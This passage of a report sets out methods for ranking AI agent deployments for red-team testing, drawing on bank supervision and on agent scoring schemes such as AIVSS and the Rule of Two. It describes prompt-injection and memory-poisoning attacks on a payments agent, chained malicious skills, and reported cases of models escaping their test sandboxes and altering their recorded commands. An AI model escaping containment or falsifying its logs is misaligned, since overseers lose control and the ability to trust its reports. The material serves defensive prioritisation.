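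#### What the reviews dispute

The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own first review that supervisors did not fully appreciate Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not do enough about the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. An official quoted in American Banker's *Fed's Barr* said the new supervisory team defaulted to the rating the bank received when it was smaller, which made downgrades harder.

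In 2026 the Federal Reserve hired an outside firm, Starling, to re-examine the 2023 bank failures (*Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). Bowman announced the early results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff and scattered decision-making, not deregulation or social media, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (Risk.net, 2026) reported that supervisors "knew, or should have known" of the risks a year before SVB collapsed.

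These findings add little new evidence yet because they rest on a reading of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. The part about deregulation is also contested. The inspector general listed the 2018 law and the rule that followed among the reasons supervision did not keep up. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, the former Federal Reserve official who designed the 2019 rule changes.

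The most important finding for ranking, on which the reviews agree, is that surveillance staff flagged the bank nine months before it failed, but the people responsible for the rating and the response moved too slowly. Similarly, a company's testers could flag the payments agent and see nothing happen because its owners want more proof before they overturn last year's good result.

### Whether examinations prevent failures

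Examiners could predict every failure without preventing any, so accurate ratings are not evidence that examinations help. However, Eisenbach and colleagues found that extra supervisory hours lower the risk of distress. Correia and colleagues summarise two other studies with similar conclusions. Kandrac and Schlusche (2020) used variation in supervisory attention and found that supervision can reduce risk-taking and the chance of failure. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) found that banks receiving more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when an industry declined. Those banks did not grow more slowly or earn less, so the added safety seems to have cost them little.

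Correia and colleagues ran a further experiment whose result looks contradictory. Federal examiners tend to give worse ratings than state examiners to a bank in the same condition. Some state-chartered banks alternate between the two, and the rotation largely determined which of them federal examiners visited in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Because supervisors were short of staff during the crisis, they concentrated on banks already identified as troubled, so an early federal visit affected a bank's treatment for years.

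Among about 3,600 banks, those with an early federal visit had about 0.5 more examinations by the end of 2013, when the average was 4.6. Their examinations lasted about three days longer, and their average rating was a quarter of a point worse. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, a large effect given the average failure rate of 3.4%.

More supervision seems to have caused more failures here because it came after the banks had made their bad loans. Stricter examiners forced them to admit the losses, cut their dividends and, in some cases, close. The failures came about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The saving was about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 23%. The other experiments mostly cover supervision that can change a bank's behaviour before it loses the money.

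A drawback of stricter supervision was that the affected banks lent less and cut staff and branches. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more examinations from that of tougher examiners, and it excludes national banks and banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Even so, it gives a reason not to judge inspectors by the number of failures alone. If red teaming leads a company to switch off three unsafe agents, the company has more failed projects but is probably better off.

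### Plants, banks and AI deployments compared

The evidence from the two fields now allows a direct comparison. The last column gives the field that an AI deployment resembles more closely.

| | Plants using RP 581 | US banks | An AI deployment is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is ranked | Pieces of equipment with one owner | Whole institutions | Plants |
| Where the probability comes from | An industry average, adjusted for damage and past inspections | Examiners' judgement, and models fitted to past downgrades or failures | Banks, for the judgement only |
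| How consequence is measured | Area affected or money lost, traced from each kind of leak | Mainly by size; CAMELS does not score it | Plants |
| Whether the inspected party reacts | Steel does not | Bankers do, before and after a visit | Banks |
| How fast a finding ages | Often over years, as metal thins | Within about two quarters for predicting failure, though some value lasts longer | Banks, but often faster |
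| Minimum frequency for everyone | None in the method, though local law may set one | Every 12 or 18 months | Plants, in most industries |

A company owns its deployments, as a refinery owns its vessels, so it can repair, restrict or remove any of them, whereas a bank supervisor has to persuade or compel the bank to act. The company can also trace the consequences of a failure by following what an agent can reach, as plant engineers do with a leak. The size of the business unit that runs the agent would be a poor measure of consequence, because a small team's agent may hold the credentials to a large bank account.

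A company has no industry average to use and too few failures to fit a model, so it has to estimate the probability of failure by structured judgement, as bank examiners do. Two judges may still give the same score for different reasons, as in the British round robin.

The people who run a deployment can prepare for a test. Banks similarly revise their accounts slightly more often in the two months before an examination, and much more often during it and just after. Passalacqua and colleagues found that Italian banks reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected examinations, which suggests that surprise visits can also uncover problems. With an AI deployment, attackers can adapt too.

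The two-quarter figure should not become a rule for AI, because a bank's loans usually go bad over months, while an engineer can change an agent's model, tools or credentials in an afternoon. That change may make a report from the same morning out of date. If nobody changes a deployment, its result may stay valid for longer, unless attackers learn something new.

Most companies can leave a low-ranked deployment untested indefinitely, because few rules outside fields such as European finance set a minimum for testing. The bank evidence is a good reason to set one voluntarily. Among the banks that had gone longest without an examination in 1987, the worst-rated tenth contained only 59% of the later failures, so a supervisor who relied on those old ratings would have missed the other 41%.

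## Scoring consequence: an agent's permissions, autonomy and reach

A company can work out much of what its agent could damage before anything goes wrong. It can list the agent's tools and credentials, check which systems these give access to, and find out who relies on the agent's output. Several groups have published scoring methods that turn this information into a number or a tier. Each method leaves something out, and some omissions are large enough to put a dangerous agent in the lowest tier.

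### What to record

An ordinary software inventory lists a program's components. It may show that an agent includes a library for browsing the web, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory for agents that includes this kind of information ("BOM" stands for "bill of materials"). Its ten groups of fields cover areas such as tools, memory, autonomy and logs.

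Eight items matter most for consequence. The right-hand column shows how the company might fill them in for the payments agent, with invented details.

| What to record | Entry for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Email reader, supplier database, ledger, bank payment service |
| Read or write access | Reads email and supplier records; writes to the ledger; makes payments |
| Whether each action can be undone | Accountants can correct the ledger; a completed payment may be lost |
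| Credentials | A bank login that works for payments up to $50,000 |
| Data | Invoices, contracts, suppliers' bank details |
| Approval steps | A clerk approves payments above $1,000 |
| Memory | Keeps notes about suppliers from one invoice to the next |
| Systems that use its output | Ledger, cash forecast, tax reports |

An agent's credentials can matter more than the approval step. If the rule that large payments go to the clerk exists only in the agent's instructions, an attacker who fools the agent can bypass the clerk, and each forged invoice could cost $50,000. If the payment service rejects any payment above $1,000 without the clerk's approval, the limit holds even when the agent fails. The record should therefore state what enforces each limit.

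Reversibility is easy to overlook because harmless-looking tools can have permanent effects. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count sending an external email, making a trade and deleting a database as irreversible. Drafting the email or flagging a database entry is reversible. They argue that irreversible tasks need stricter limits on an agent's authority. A reversible mistake can be undone only if somebody notices it in time, so the record should also name who would notice.

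Memory matters because an instruction that an attacker plants once can influence later tasks. A forged note saying that a supplier has changed banks might misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

The company should also compare the permissions each agent holds with those it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) provides a way to measure the difference, using 600 tasks from an invented company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it requires. There are 15 permissions, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, and an agent that holds all of them scores 31. If the document search needs one permission of weight 2 and one of weight 1, but an engineer gave it all 15, its excess is 31 minus 3, or 28. Removing that excess usually takes less work than testing what an attacker could do with it, and it lowers the consequence of every attack.

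Some entries will be unknown at first, and Dutta and Moharir's format lets reviewers mark them that way. For ranking, it is safer to score an unknown credential as broad until someone checks it because, as with the uninspected vessel, most of the risk may come from the bad case that nobody has ruled out.

### Scoring a flaw that testers have found

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has extended this to agents in AIVSS, the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System. Version 0.8 works in two steps:

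uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift is based on the idea that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can act on it. It raises the flaw's CVSS score part of the way to 10, and raises it further for more capable agents.

The factor sum adds up the scores of ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, contact with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working method of exploiting it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

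Suppose testers find a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 in the coding agent. The agent might score 1 each for tools, language, context, unpredictability and self-modification. It might score 0.5 for autonomy, because an engineer approves each release, and 0.5 each for opacity, memory and contact with other agents. It scores 0 for identity because it always runs under the same account. The factors sum to 7. With a published method of attack, the uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7, and the final score is 8.7, which falls in the AIVSS High range of 7.0 to 8.9. Strong safeguards would cut the score to 5.8, which is Medium.

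That drop depends on assessors judging the safeguards to be strong. OWASP counts safeguards as strong only if someone has validated them and they work consistently under real conditions, and it tells assessors to use 1 unless they can demonstrate something better. This is a sensible default, but it means that the largest adjustment in the formula depends on information that often comes from a red team. Even a flaw that scores 10 falls to 6.7, or Medium, once assessors accept that the safeguards are strong.

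For agents with many of the ten features, the formula gives different flaws similar scores. With a factor sum of 7 and a multiplier of 0.97, no flaw can score below about 6.8 before mitigation, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 0.5 or more is High. Scores are also close together in OWASP's ten worked examples, where CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 but, with no mitigation, all ten end up High or Critical, seven of them Critical. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so assessors are not supposed to rank those seven by their decimals.

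The lowest-scoring of the ten examples concerns an online assistant with no tools. An attacker gradually steers it into giving inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. In another example, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply, which scores 9.2. The two scores are only one band apart, although the second attack would do far more harm.

Part of the reason is that the ten features count equally. An agent that is opaque, unpredictable and controlled by natural language gets the same uplift as one with full autonomy, powerful tools and the ability to change identity. None of the ten covers whether an action can be undone or how much money is at stake. CVSS has separate ratings for damage to other systems. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything a compromised agent can reach, but its own water example rates the effect on other systems as none.

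This crowding does not always happen. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used AIVSS to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. Only eight reached High in any of the five deployment designs.

AIVSS is less useful for deciding what to test first, because it rates a flaw, and an untested agent has no known flaws to rate. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to class each system as High, Moderate or Low risk and decide whether it needs more red teaming. For an untested system, the committee would have to imagine a flaw and guess its CVSS score. If the flaw in the coding agent were only theoretical, it would score 7.4, but most of that would come from the guessed CVSS score of 6.0. AIVSS is more useful after a test, when engineers have a list of real flaws and must decide which to fix first.

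### Scoring an agent before anyone has tested it

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, offer a score that needs no known flaw. They designed it for banks, whose usual model inventories do not record what a model is able to do. (The agencies' new guidance on models, SR 26-2, leaves agents out.) The Degree of Autonomy score, published in July 2026, is:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

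Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. The head of the business line sets it, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. Autonomy runs from 1 to 5:

1. A person approves every action.
2. The agent acts after a timeout unless a person stops it.
3. A person reviews the logs each day.
4. The agent refers exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
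5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads from an outside service, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes, and 5 for each that makes irreversible changes. The maximum score is 20.

The highest possible R is 38. An agent is in Tier 1, the top tier, if it scores at least 28.5, and in Tier 2 if it scores at least 15.2. Before a Tier 1 agent can run outside development, it must pass adversarial tests with injected instructions and tests of extreme inputs to its tools. A Tier 3 agent needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs. Narayanan and Nagaraj do not list the tests for Tier 2.

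The table applies the formula to several agents. The first comes from their simulation, and the others are invented.

| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Tool score | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and document indexer | 2 | 1 | 60 that read internal data | 20 (capped from 30) | 9.2 | 3 |
| Document search | 1 | 5 | 2 that read internal data | 1 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Payments agent | 8 | 4 | Email, supplier records, ledger, payments | 9 | 22.8 | 2 |
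| Wire-transfer agent that acts after a timeout | 10 | 2 | 1 irreversible | 5 | 14.0 | 3 |
| Same agent, daily log review | 10 | 3 | 1 irreversible | 5 | 20.0 | 2 |
| Same agent, exceptions only | 10 | 4 | 1 irreversible | 5 | 26.0 | 2 |
| Same agent, exceptions only, more tools | 10 | 4 | 3 irreversible | 15 | 30.0 | 1 |
| Same agent, no review | 10 | 5 | 1 irreversible | 5 | 32.0 | 1 |

The cap is there for agents like the indexer, which has more tools than any other agent in the simulation but can only use them to read internal data. Without the cap, adding its tool points to impact times autonomy would give it a score of 32, higher than the scores of many agents that can change something. With the cap, tools add at most 8 points to R, so a long list of tools can't lift an otherwise harmless agent out of Tier 3, which is where the indexer belongs.

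The formula underrates the wire-transfer agent. The agent has the highest possible impact and can send money that may be impossible to recover. But because a person could stop it before the timeout, its autonomy is only 2 and its score is 14.0. That puts it in Tier 3, where the rules do not require adversarial testing.

The low score would be reasonable if somebody always checked each transfer before the timeout, but an attacker could send the request at night, or send hundreds at once so that nobody has time to read them all. Multiplying impact by autonomy lowers the score as if human oversight always worked, before anyone has tested it. The problem is clearer at autonomy 3, because a person who reads the logs the next day can find a fraudulent transfer but may be too late to stop it. No agent with autonomy 3 or lower can reach Tier 1, however severe its impact and however many tools it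 has.

The number of tools also matters more than the cap suggests. At autonomy 4, an agent that can make wire transfers is in Tier 2 with one or two irreversible tools and in Tier 1 with three, although an attacker may need only one.

The method can also underrate agents that read sensitive data. Narayanan and Nagaraj's benchmark for an impact of 1 is an agent that only retrieves information. An assessor who followed it would give the document search 3.4, close to the minimum, although it can read every contract and personnel file. Its tools also add less to the score than tools that read public market prices, because the weights depend on where the data is, not on how sensitive it is. A careful assessor could set the impact higher, but that would go against the benchmark.

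The company could fix the worst of these cases with a rule that puts an agent in the top tier, whatever the rest of its score, if it can take an irreversible action above a set amount or read data whose release would cause serious harm. This is like using a vessel's highest consequence score instead of its average. A decision tree can express such a rule directly, and OWASP is developing one to use alongside AIVSS.

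### Adding data, memory and safeguards

Dutta and Moharir's score covers some of what the Degree of Autonomy score leaves out. It has six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its riskiest tool, how sensitive its data is, its exposure to the outside, how long its memory lasts, and how weak its governance is. Governance counts as weaker if risky tools need no approval, logs are missing, nobody can stop the agent in an emergency, people can change its prompts freely, or its credentials are too broad.

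Scoring an agent by its riskiest tool avoids the problem of adding up tools, since one wire-transfer tool is enough for the top score. Including data sensitivity would raise the document search's score somewhat to account for the personnel files.

The score averaged 53.5 out of 100 across 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants, document search tools and multi-agent systems. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent with high autonomy, the riskiest class of tool and access to internal data, scored highest at 71.0. It was the only agent rated High, and none was rated Critical or Low.

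Dutta and Moharir also plotted the agents by autonomy, riskiest tool and data sensitivity. Seven of the 13 fell in the corner where autonomy and tool risk were both high. They treat that position as a sign that an agent deserves priority in review. A company with time for a few deep tests would get one High-band agent from the six-input score, but seven unranked agents from that corner of the plot.

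*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes a similar scheme with twelve inputs. It gives a typical autonomous agent an average score of 2.33 and places it in Tier 3, mainly because of its high autonomy and its scores of 3 on several inputs. Tier 3 is the high-risk tier in ARC but the lowest tier in the Degree of Autonomy scheme, so companies that exchange ratings need to check whether a higher tier number means more or less risk.

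When a score decides what to test, giving an agent credit for an approval step that nobody has attacked moves the agent down the list, and nobody may find out that the step does not work. It would be safer to keep two scores. The first would assume that every untested safeguard fails and measure how bad the result could be. The second would give credit only for safeguards that have passed a test. A large gap between the scores would mean the company relies heavily on its safeguards, which is a good reason to test them regularly.

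### Reach as a graph

Some agents do little harm directly but can cause a lot through other agents. OWASP describes a logistics company in which an attacker takes over a minor agent that reports the stock at one warehouse. The agent reports a shortage of a part that the warehouse has plenty of. A central planning agent trusts the report and orders other warehouses to send their stock there, which creates real shortages elsewhere.

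Engineers can map such effects with a graph. They draw a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every other agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. To find what a failure could affect, they start at the failed agent and follow the arrows as far as they lead.

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated this for an invented bank with 17 agents and 15 arrows between them. When the agent that executes trades failed a test, the system blocked the two agents that used its output directly, one monitoring position limits and the other calculating exposure to trading partners. It then blocked four more that depended on those two: an alert system, two data lookup agents and a report formatter. The other ten kept running.

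They simulated only that failure, but following the same arrows gives the count for any other agent in their inventory:

| Agent that fails | R | Tier | Other agents blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | 35.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Credit decisions | 33.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Portfolio risk | 31.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Capital reports | 29.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Position limits | 20.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Document classification | 16.2 | 2 | 2 |

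The simulation illustrates the method well but is not evidence of how errors spread in practice. Its rule is that everything downstream of a failure stops, so the count of six follows from how the researchers drew the arrows. In a real company, if one source went wrong, a report formatter with two sources might keep working or catch the error.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also leave the graph out of the tiers. They calculate R from an agent's own impact, autonomy and tools, and use the graph only to decide what to block after a failure. They have good reason to separate the two, since otherwise every high-risk agent might be blocked merely for being high-risk. But this means an agent's tier does not reflect how many others depend on it. For example, the position limit monitor can disrupt as many agents as the capital reporter, which is one tier higher.

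The simulation also leaves out the most worrying arrangement, in which a minor agent feeds a powerful one, as happened in the warehouse attack. All four Tier 1 agents are at the start of the graph, and no Tier 3 agent has anything downstream.

Suppose the company adds a small agent that looks up suppliers' bank details for the payments agent. With an impact of 2, an autonomy of 5 and one tool that reads internal data, it scores 6.2, which puts it in Tier 3. But an attacker who controls it can redirect payments. A simple correction is to give each agent the highest impact of anything downstream of it. The lookup agent would then take on the payments agent's impact of 8, which would raise its score to 24.2 and move it to Tier 2.

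In a tightly connected company, this correction could push almost every agent into the upper tiers, and the ranking would no longer help decide which to red team first. The company can limit this by not carrying impact over between two agents when an independent check separates them, such as a bank service that confirms the account holder's name. As with the other safeguards, someone should first test that the check works.

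Two agents may use the same credentials, memory or underlying model without exchanging any output, so arrows between agents can miss these links. If an attacker can extract a shared password from one agent, the other is also at risk. The company should add points to the graph for shared credentials, data stores and models, with arrows to every agent that uses them. The graph would then show that a failure of the language model can reach all four of its deployments.

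### Whether the scores are right

The inputs to these scores have clear definitions, but most of the weights are the designers' choices. OWASP describes its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional until organisations report how well safeguards work. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that they chose the cap of 20 for their simulation and that a real bank would have to calibrate it with its own data.

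To test whether the scores are consistent, Dutta and Moharir built a second scorer with different weights and ran both on their 13 agents. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a list of 13, an agent's position would typically differ by two or three places between the two rankings. The scorers gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The order is therefore more dependable than the labels, and a company that gave a deep test to every agent labelled High might test quite different agents depending on which scorer it used.

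Both scorers also used the same descriptions of the agents. If a description left out a credential, both would miss it, so even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that the scores were accurate. The comparison of nuclear inspection methods had the same weakness, because several of the methods were related.

Agreement can fall sharply when assessors see different evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well an agent's safety features are built, from level 0 to level 7. When AI judges rated the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 agents stayed at the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw different evidence about the same agents. A company may therefore gain more from improving its records than from improving its scoring formula.

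No published study appears to have checked any of these scores against later incidents. Naik and colleagues call their levels unvalidated and propose a study to test them. They also cite the closest thing to an outside check, a comparison of CLEAR scores with the opinions of 15 managers of company deployments about how ready the agents were. CLEAR, which combines agents' cost, speed, accuracy, safety and reliability, had a correlation of 0.83 with those opinions, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. But the comparison did not count failures.

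Until companies pool reports of what went wrong with their agents, teams can use a consequence score to help organise their judgement, but they should not use it to overrule a tester who can describe a plausible way for a low-ranked agent to do serious harm.

### When an agent can reach more than its record shows

All these scores depend on an accurate description of the agent. Dutta and Moharir tested a tool that compares two versions of an agent's record and flags any new powers. They made 33 changes to the records, such as adding tools or removing approval steps, and the tool found them all. But it would miss a new credential that an engineer gave to a live agent without recording it.

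Incidents in 2026 showed how far an agent's actual reach can exceed its declared reach. Charnock and colleagues describe cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models under test escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into other organisations' systems. At Anthropic and Meta, staff had set up the environment wrongly, so the models had internet access they were not meant to have. At OpenAI, the models exploited a weakness in a service that supplied software packages to their environment.

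If a setting was wrong, the record was false from the start, and checking the network could have revealed the error. An exploited weakness is different because the record may have correctly listed what the agent was permitted to do, but not what it could do. A consequence score based only on permissions would miss both problems.

These tests measured hacking ability, so the models had been told to break into systems. An invoice-reading agent is much less likely to look for a way out unprompted. But network misconfigurations are common in any company, and an attacker who takes over the payments agent could tell it to look for them.

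Combining harmless parts can also extend an agent's reach. Many agents now load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one skill that copies passwords and keys into a backup folder, and another that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site to help with debugging. Each has a legitimate purpose, but an attacker who gets the agent to run one after the other can publish the company's keys without altering either skill.

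Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from popular public repositories and confirmed 53 weaknesses in individual skills but only two that came from combining skills. Dangerous combinations may be uncommon, or the scanner may have missed some, but a list that describes each skill separately would not reveal the two that were confirmed.

What an agent can do depends on the permission settings of the software that runs it. A skill's list of tools does not restrict the agent. If a user has chosen "always allow" for a command, the agent can run it again without asking, even though the record may still show an approval step.

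A company can check most of this before it calculates a score. Charnock and colleagues suggest several suitable checks for the internal agents of AI developers, and other companies could adapt them:

- Ask the systems that grant access what the agent can do. The bank's settings show the true payment limit, whatever the agent's configuration file states.
- Try what the record rules out, using harmless targets. Testers could have the payments agent send a large sum to the company's own test account, or have the document search open an outside website.
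- Instruct a capable model to escape from the agent's sandbox, and measure how long it takes for anyone to notice.
- See whether the agent can obtain credentials, data or computing power that its task does not require.
- Review how agents get new permissions and who approves them, because a correct record can become wrong with the next request.

The first check may take minutes, while an escape test needs skilled people. It makes sense to run the quick checks on every agent and keep the others for agents that would score highly if their safeguards failed.

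The company should also record how strong the evidence for each entry is. In Naik and colleagues' scheme, an agent can reach at most two of the seven levels above zero on documents and code alone. To reach the others, its safety features must have worked in actual runs. Similarly, "the clerk approves large payments" should count for less if it comes from a policy document than if a tester has tried to get a large payment through without the clerk's approval and failed.

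An agent's own logs are useful for these checks but can be incomplete or inaccurate. Investigators of the OpenAI incident estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found signs that agents had used techniques to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they actually ran. To learn what the payments agent has done, the company should compare the agent's log with the bank's list of payments.

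## Scoring exposure: who can attack a deployment, and how often

Attackers choose their targets, so an estimate of how often an AI deployment will fail under attack can't start from a generic failure frequency, as a plant engineer's estimate for corrosion can. A fraudster who finds the payments agent well guarded can try the small agent that looks up bank details for it, and can reuse a method that works on one agent against every similar one. When someone publishes a good attack, the failure rate changes for every deployment open to it. Even a company with complete records of past incidents would therefore have no stable average to scale up or down.

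### Why multiplying the factors can mislead

Security planners have long used a formula that resembles the one in RP 581:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be scored by multiplying threat, the probability that somebody attacks, by vulnerability, the probability that the attack succeeds, and by consequence. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on this formula to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula leaves out correlations between them, and that its scores cannot show how best to divide a defence budget.

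The correlations alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack on the coding agent would always cost $50,000, while one on the payments agent would cost $10,000 in nine weeks out of ten and $310,000 in the tenth, when the large invoices fall due. The payments agent's average is $40,000. If attackers strike each agent in 10% of weeks and always succeed, the formula gives $5,000 a week for the coding agent and $4,000 for the payments agent. But a patient fraudster would wait for the large invoices, which would raise the payments agent's expected loss to $31,000 a week.

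A ranking can also become wrong because attackers learn what it says. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker picks the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might choose the attack the experts ranked first.

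Keeping the ranking secret does not remove the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. A success kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for both. A simple analysis predicts B and puts the whole budget there. The expected deaths, worked out from their figures, depend on what the attacker can learn first:

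| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Whole budget on B | Budget split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, splitting the budget is safer because its worst case is less than half as bad. Attackers of AI systems can often do this kind of research cheaply. Someone who suspects that the payments agent runs on a particular public model can practice attacks on that model for weeks before sending an invoice.

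Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the product in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They accepted that terrorists adapt and discussed game theory as a further tool, but considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already allow for what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work at full scale. The critics Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The National Academies cited Cox in a review of the department's risk analysis, and warned that the pitfalls of such tools are sometimes minor but might sometimes invalidate the results.

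The counterexamples show that the formula can fail, but not how often it does in practice. Cox's alternative is to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose the defence that leaves the least harm. That requires some idea of what attackers want and can do, which a company may not have. The company can still do a modest version by recording exposure and consequence separately, instead of relying only on their product, and by asking what the same attacker would try next whenever it strengthens a deployment.

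### Five things a company can measure

A company can learn a lot about the opportunities it gives attackers, though it can't observe their intentions. The figures below are invented.

| Input | Public chatbot | Document search | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put instructions in front of it | Anyone online | Employees, authors of outside documents | Employees, authors of public code and web pages | Anyone who can email an invoice |
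| Share of its reading that outsiders wrote | 95% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Runs a month | 50,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| What an attacker would gain | Embarrassing replies | Contracts and personal data | A way into the company's products | Money |
| Is a working attack public? | Yes | General methods only | Yes, for a similar agent | General methods only |

The score in the second row should depend on who wrote the content, not where the company stores it. A supplier's contract is still untrusted text after an employee saves it to an internal folder. Add-ons such as skills count too. Gandhi and colleagues cite an analysis of one campaign that placed 1,184 malicious skills on a public marketplace. A skill written in good faith can also expose the agent to attack, for example by telling it to run commands it finds on a web page, which gives the page's author control over what the agent does.

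The exposure score should include what an attacker could gain, because that affects how many people will try. This gain can differ a lot from the company's loss. Leaked personnel files could cost the company more than a stolen payment, but a thief may find the payment easier to use.

A public attack on an AI system matters for longer than one on ordinary software, where a small code change can often fix the flaw. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to defend image classifiers against images altered to fool them, with little progress. The company should therefore treat a published method as usable until its own testers have tried it and failed.

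### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reduces the grading to three yes-or-no questions about an agent:

- A: Can it process untrustworthy inputs?
- B: Can it access sensitive systems or private data?
- C: Can it change something or communicate with the outside?

Until developers can reliably detect hidden instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should run only under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker could order to forward the user's inbox. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or requiring approval before it writes to anyone new.

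By this test, the chatbot has only property A. The document search has A and B, because some of its files came from outside. The coding agent and the payments agent have all three, and the payments agent breaks the rule whenever it pays a small invoice on its own. Anyone with a good record of permissions can do this grading in minutes, and it identifies the two agents that most need attention.

However, the grades are coarse. An agent that processes one outside document a year gets the same answer to question A as one that reads a million. Two properties can also be enough for serious harm. An agent that reads public web pages and posts to the company's website could publish a false profit warning without access to private data. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail, such as when a user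 approves a warning without reading it.

### Exposure levels in SSVC

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree for choosing which software flaws to fix first. Its publisher, CERT/CC, is a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *System Exposure* defines three levels:

- Small: a local program, or one on a highly controlled network.
- Controlled: a networked service with some restrictions on access or other safeguards that reliably interrupt an attack.
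- Open: a service on the internet or another network where nobody can plausibly restrict access. Web and email servers are examples.

The assessor rates the system as the company has set it up, not as its makers intended. A car part may seem isolated until somebody connects a mobile data device to the same internal network. A system that isn't open still counts as controlled if other machines on its network can browse the web or receive email. By analogy, the chatbot and the payments agent would be open, since the agent acts on email from strangers even if its server sits behind a firewall. The document search would probably be controlled.

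CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* combines exposure with three other facts: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or has published a method, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how badly people or the organisation's mission would suffer. The tree has 72 combinations. These are the results for a flaw that attackers can automate and that has a very high impact:

| Evidence of exploitation | Small exposure | Controlled | Open |
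|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled maintenance | Scheduled maintenance | Sooner than scheduled |
| Public method | Scheduled maintenance | Sooner than scheduled | Sooner than scheduled |
| Active attacks | Sooner than scheduled | Sooner than scheduled | Immediately |

Only three of the 72 combinations result in immediate action, and all three involve both open exposure and active attacks. If the impact is low, even an open system under automated attack ranks one step below immediate action.

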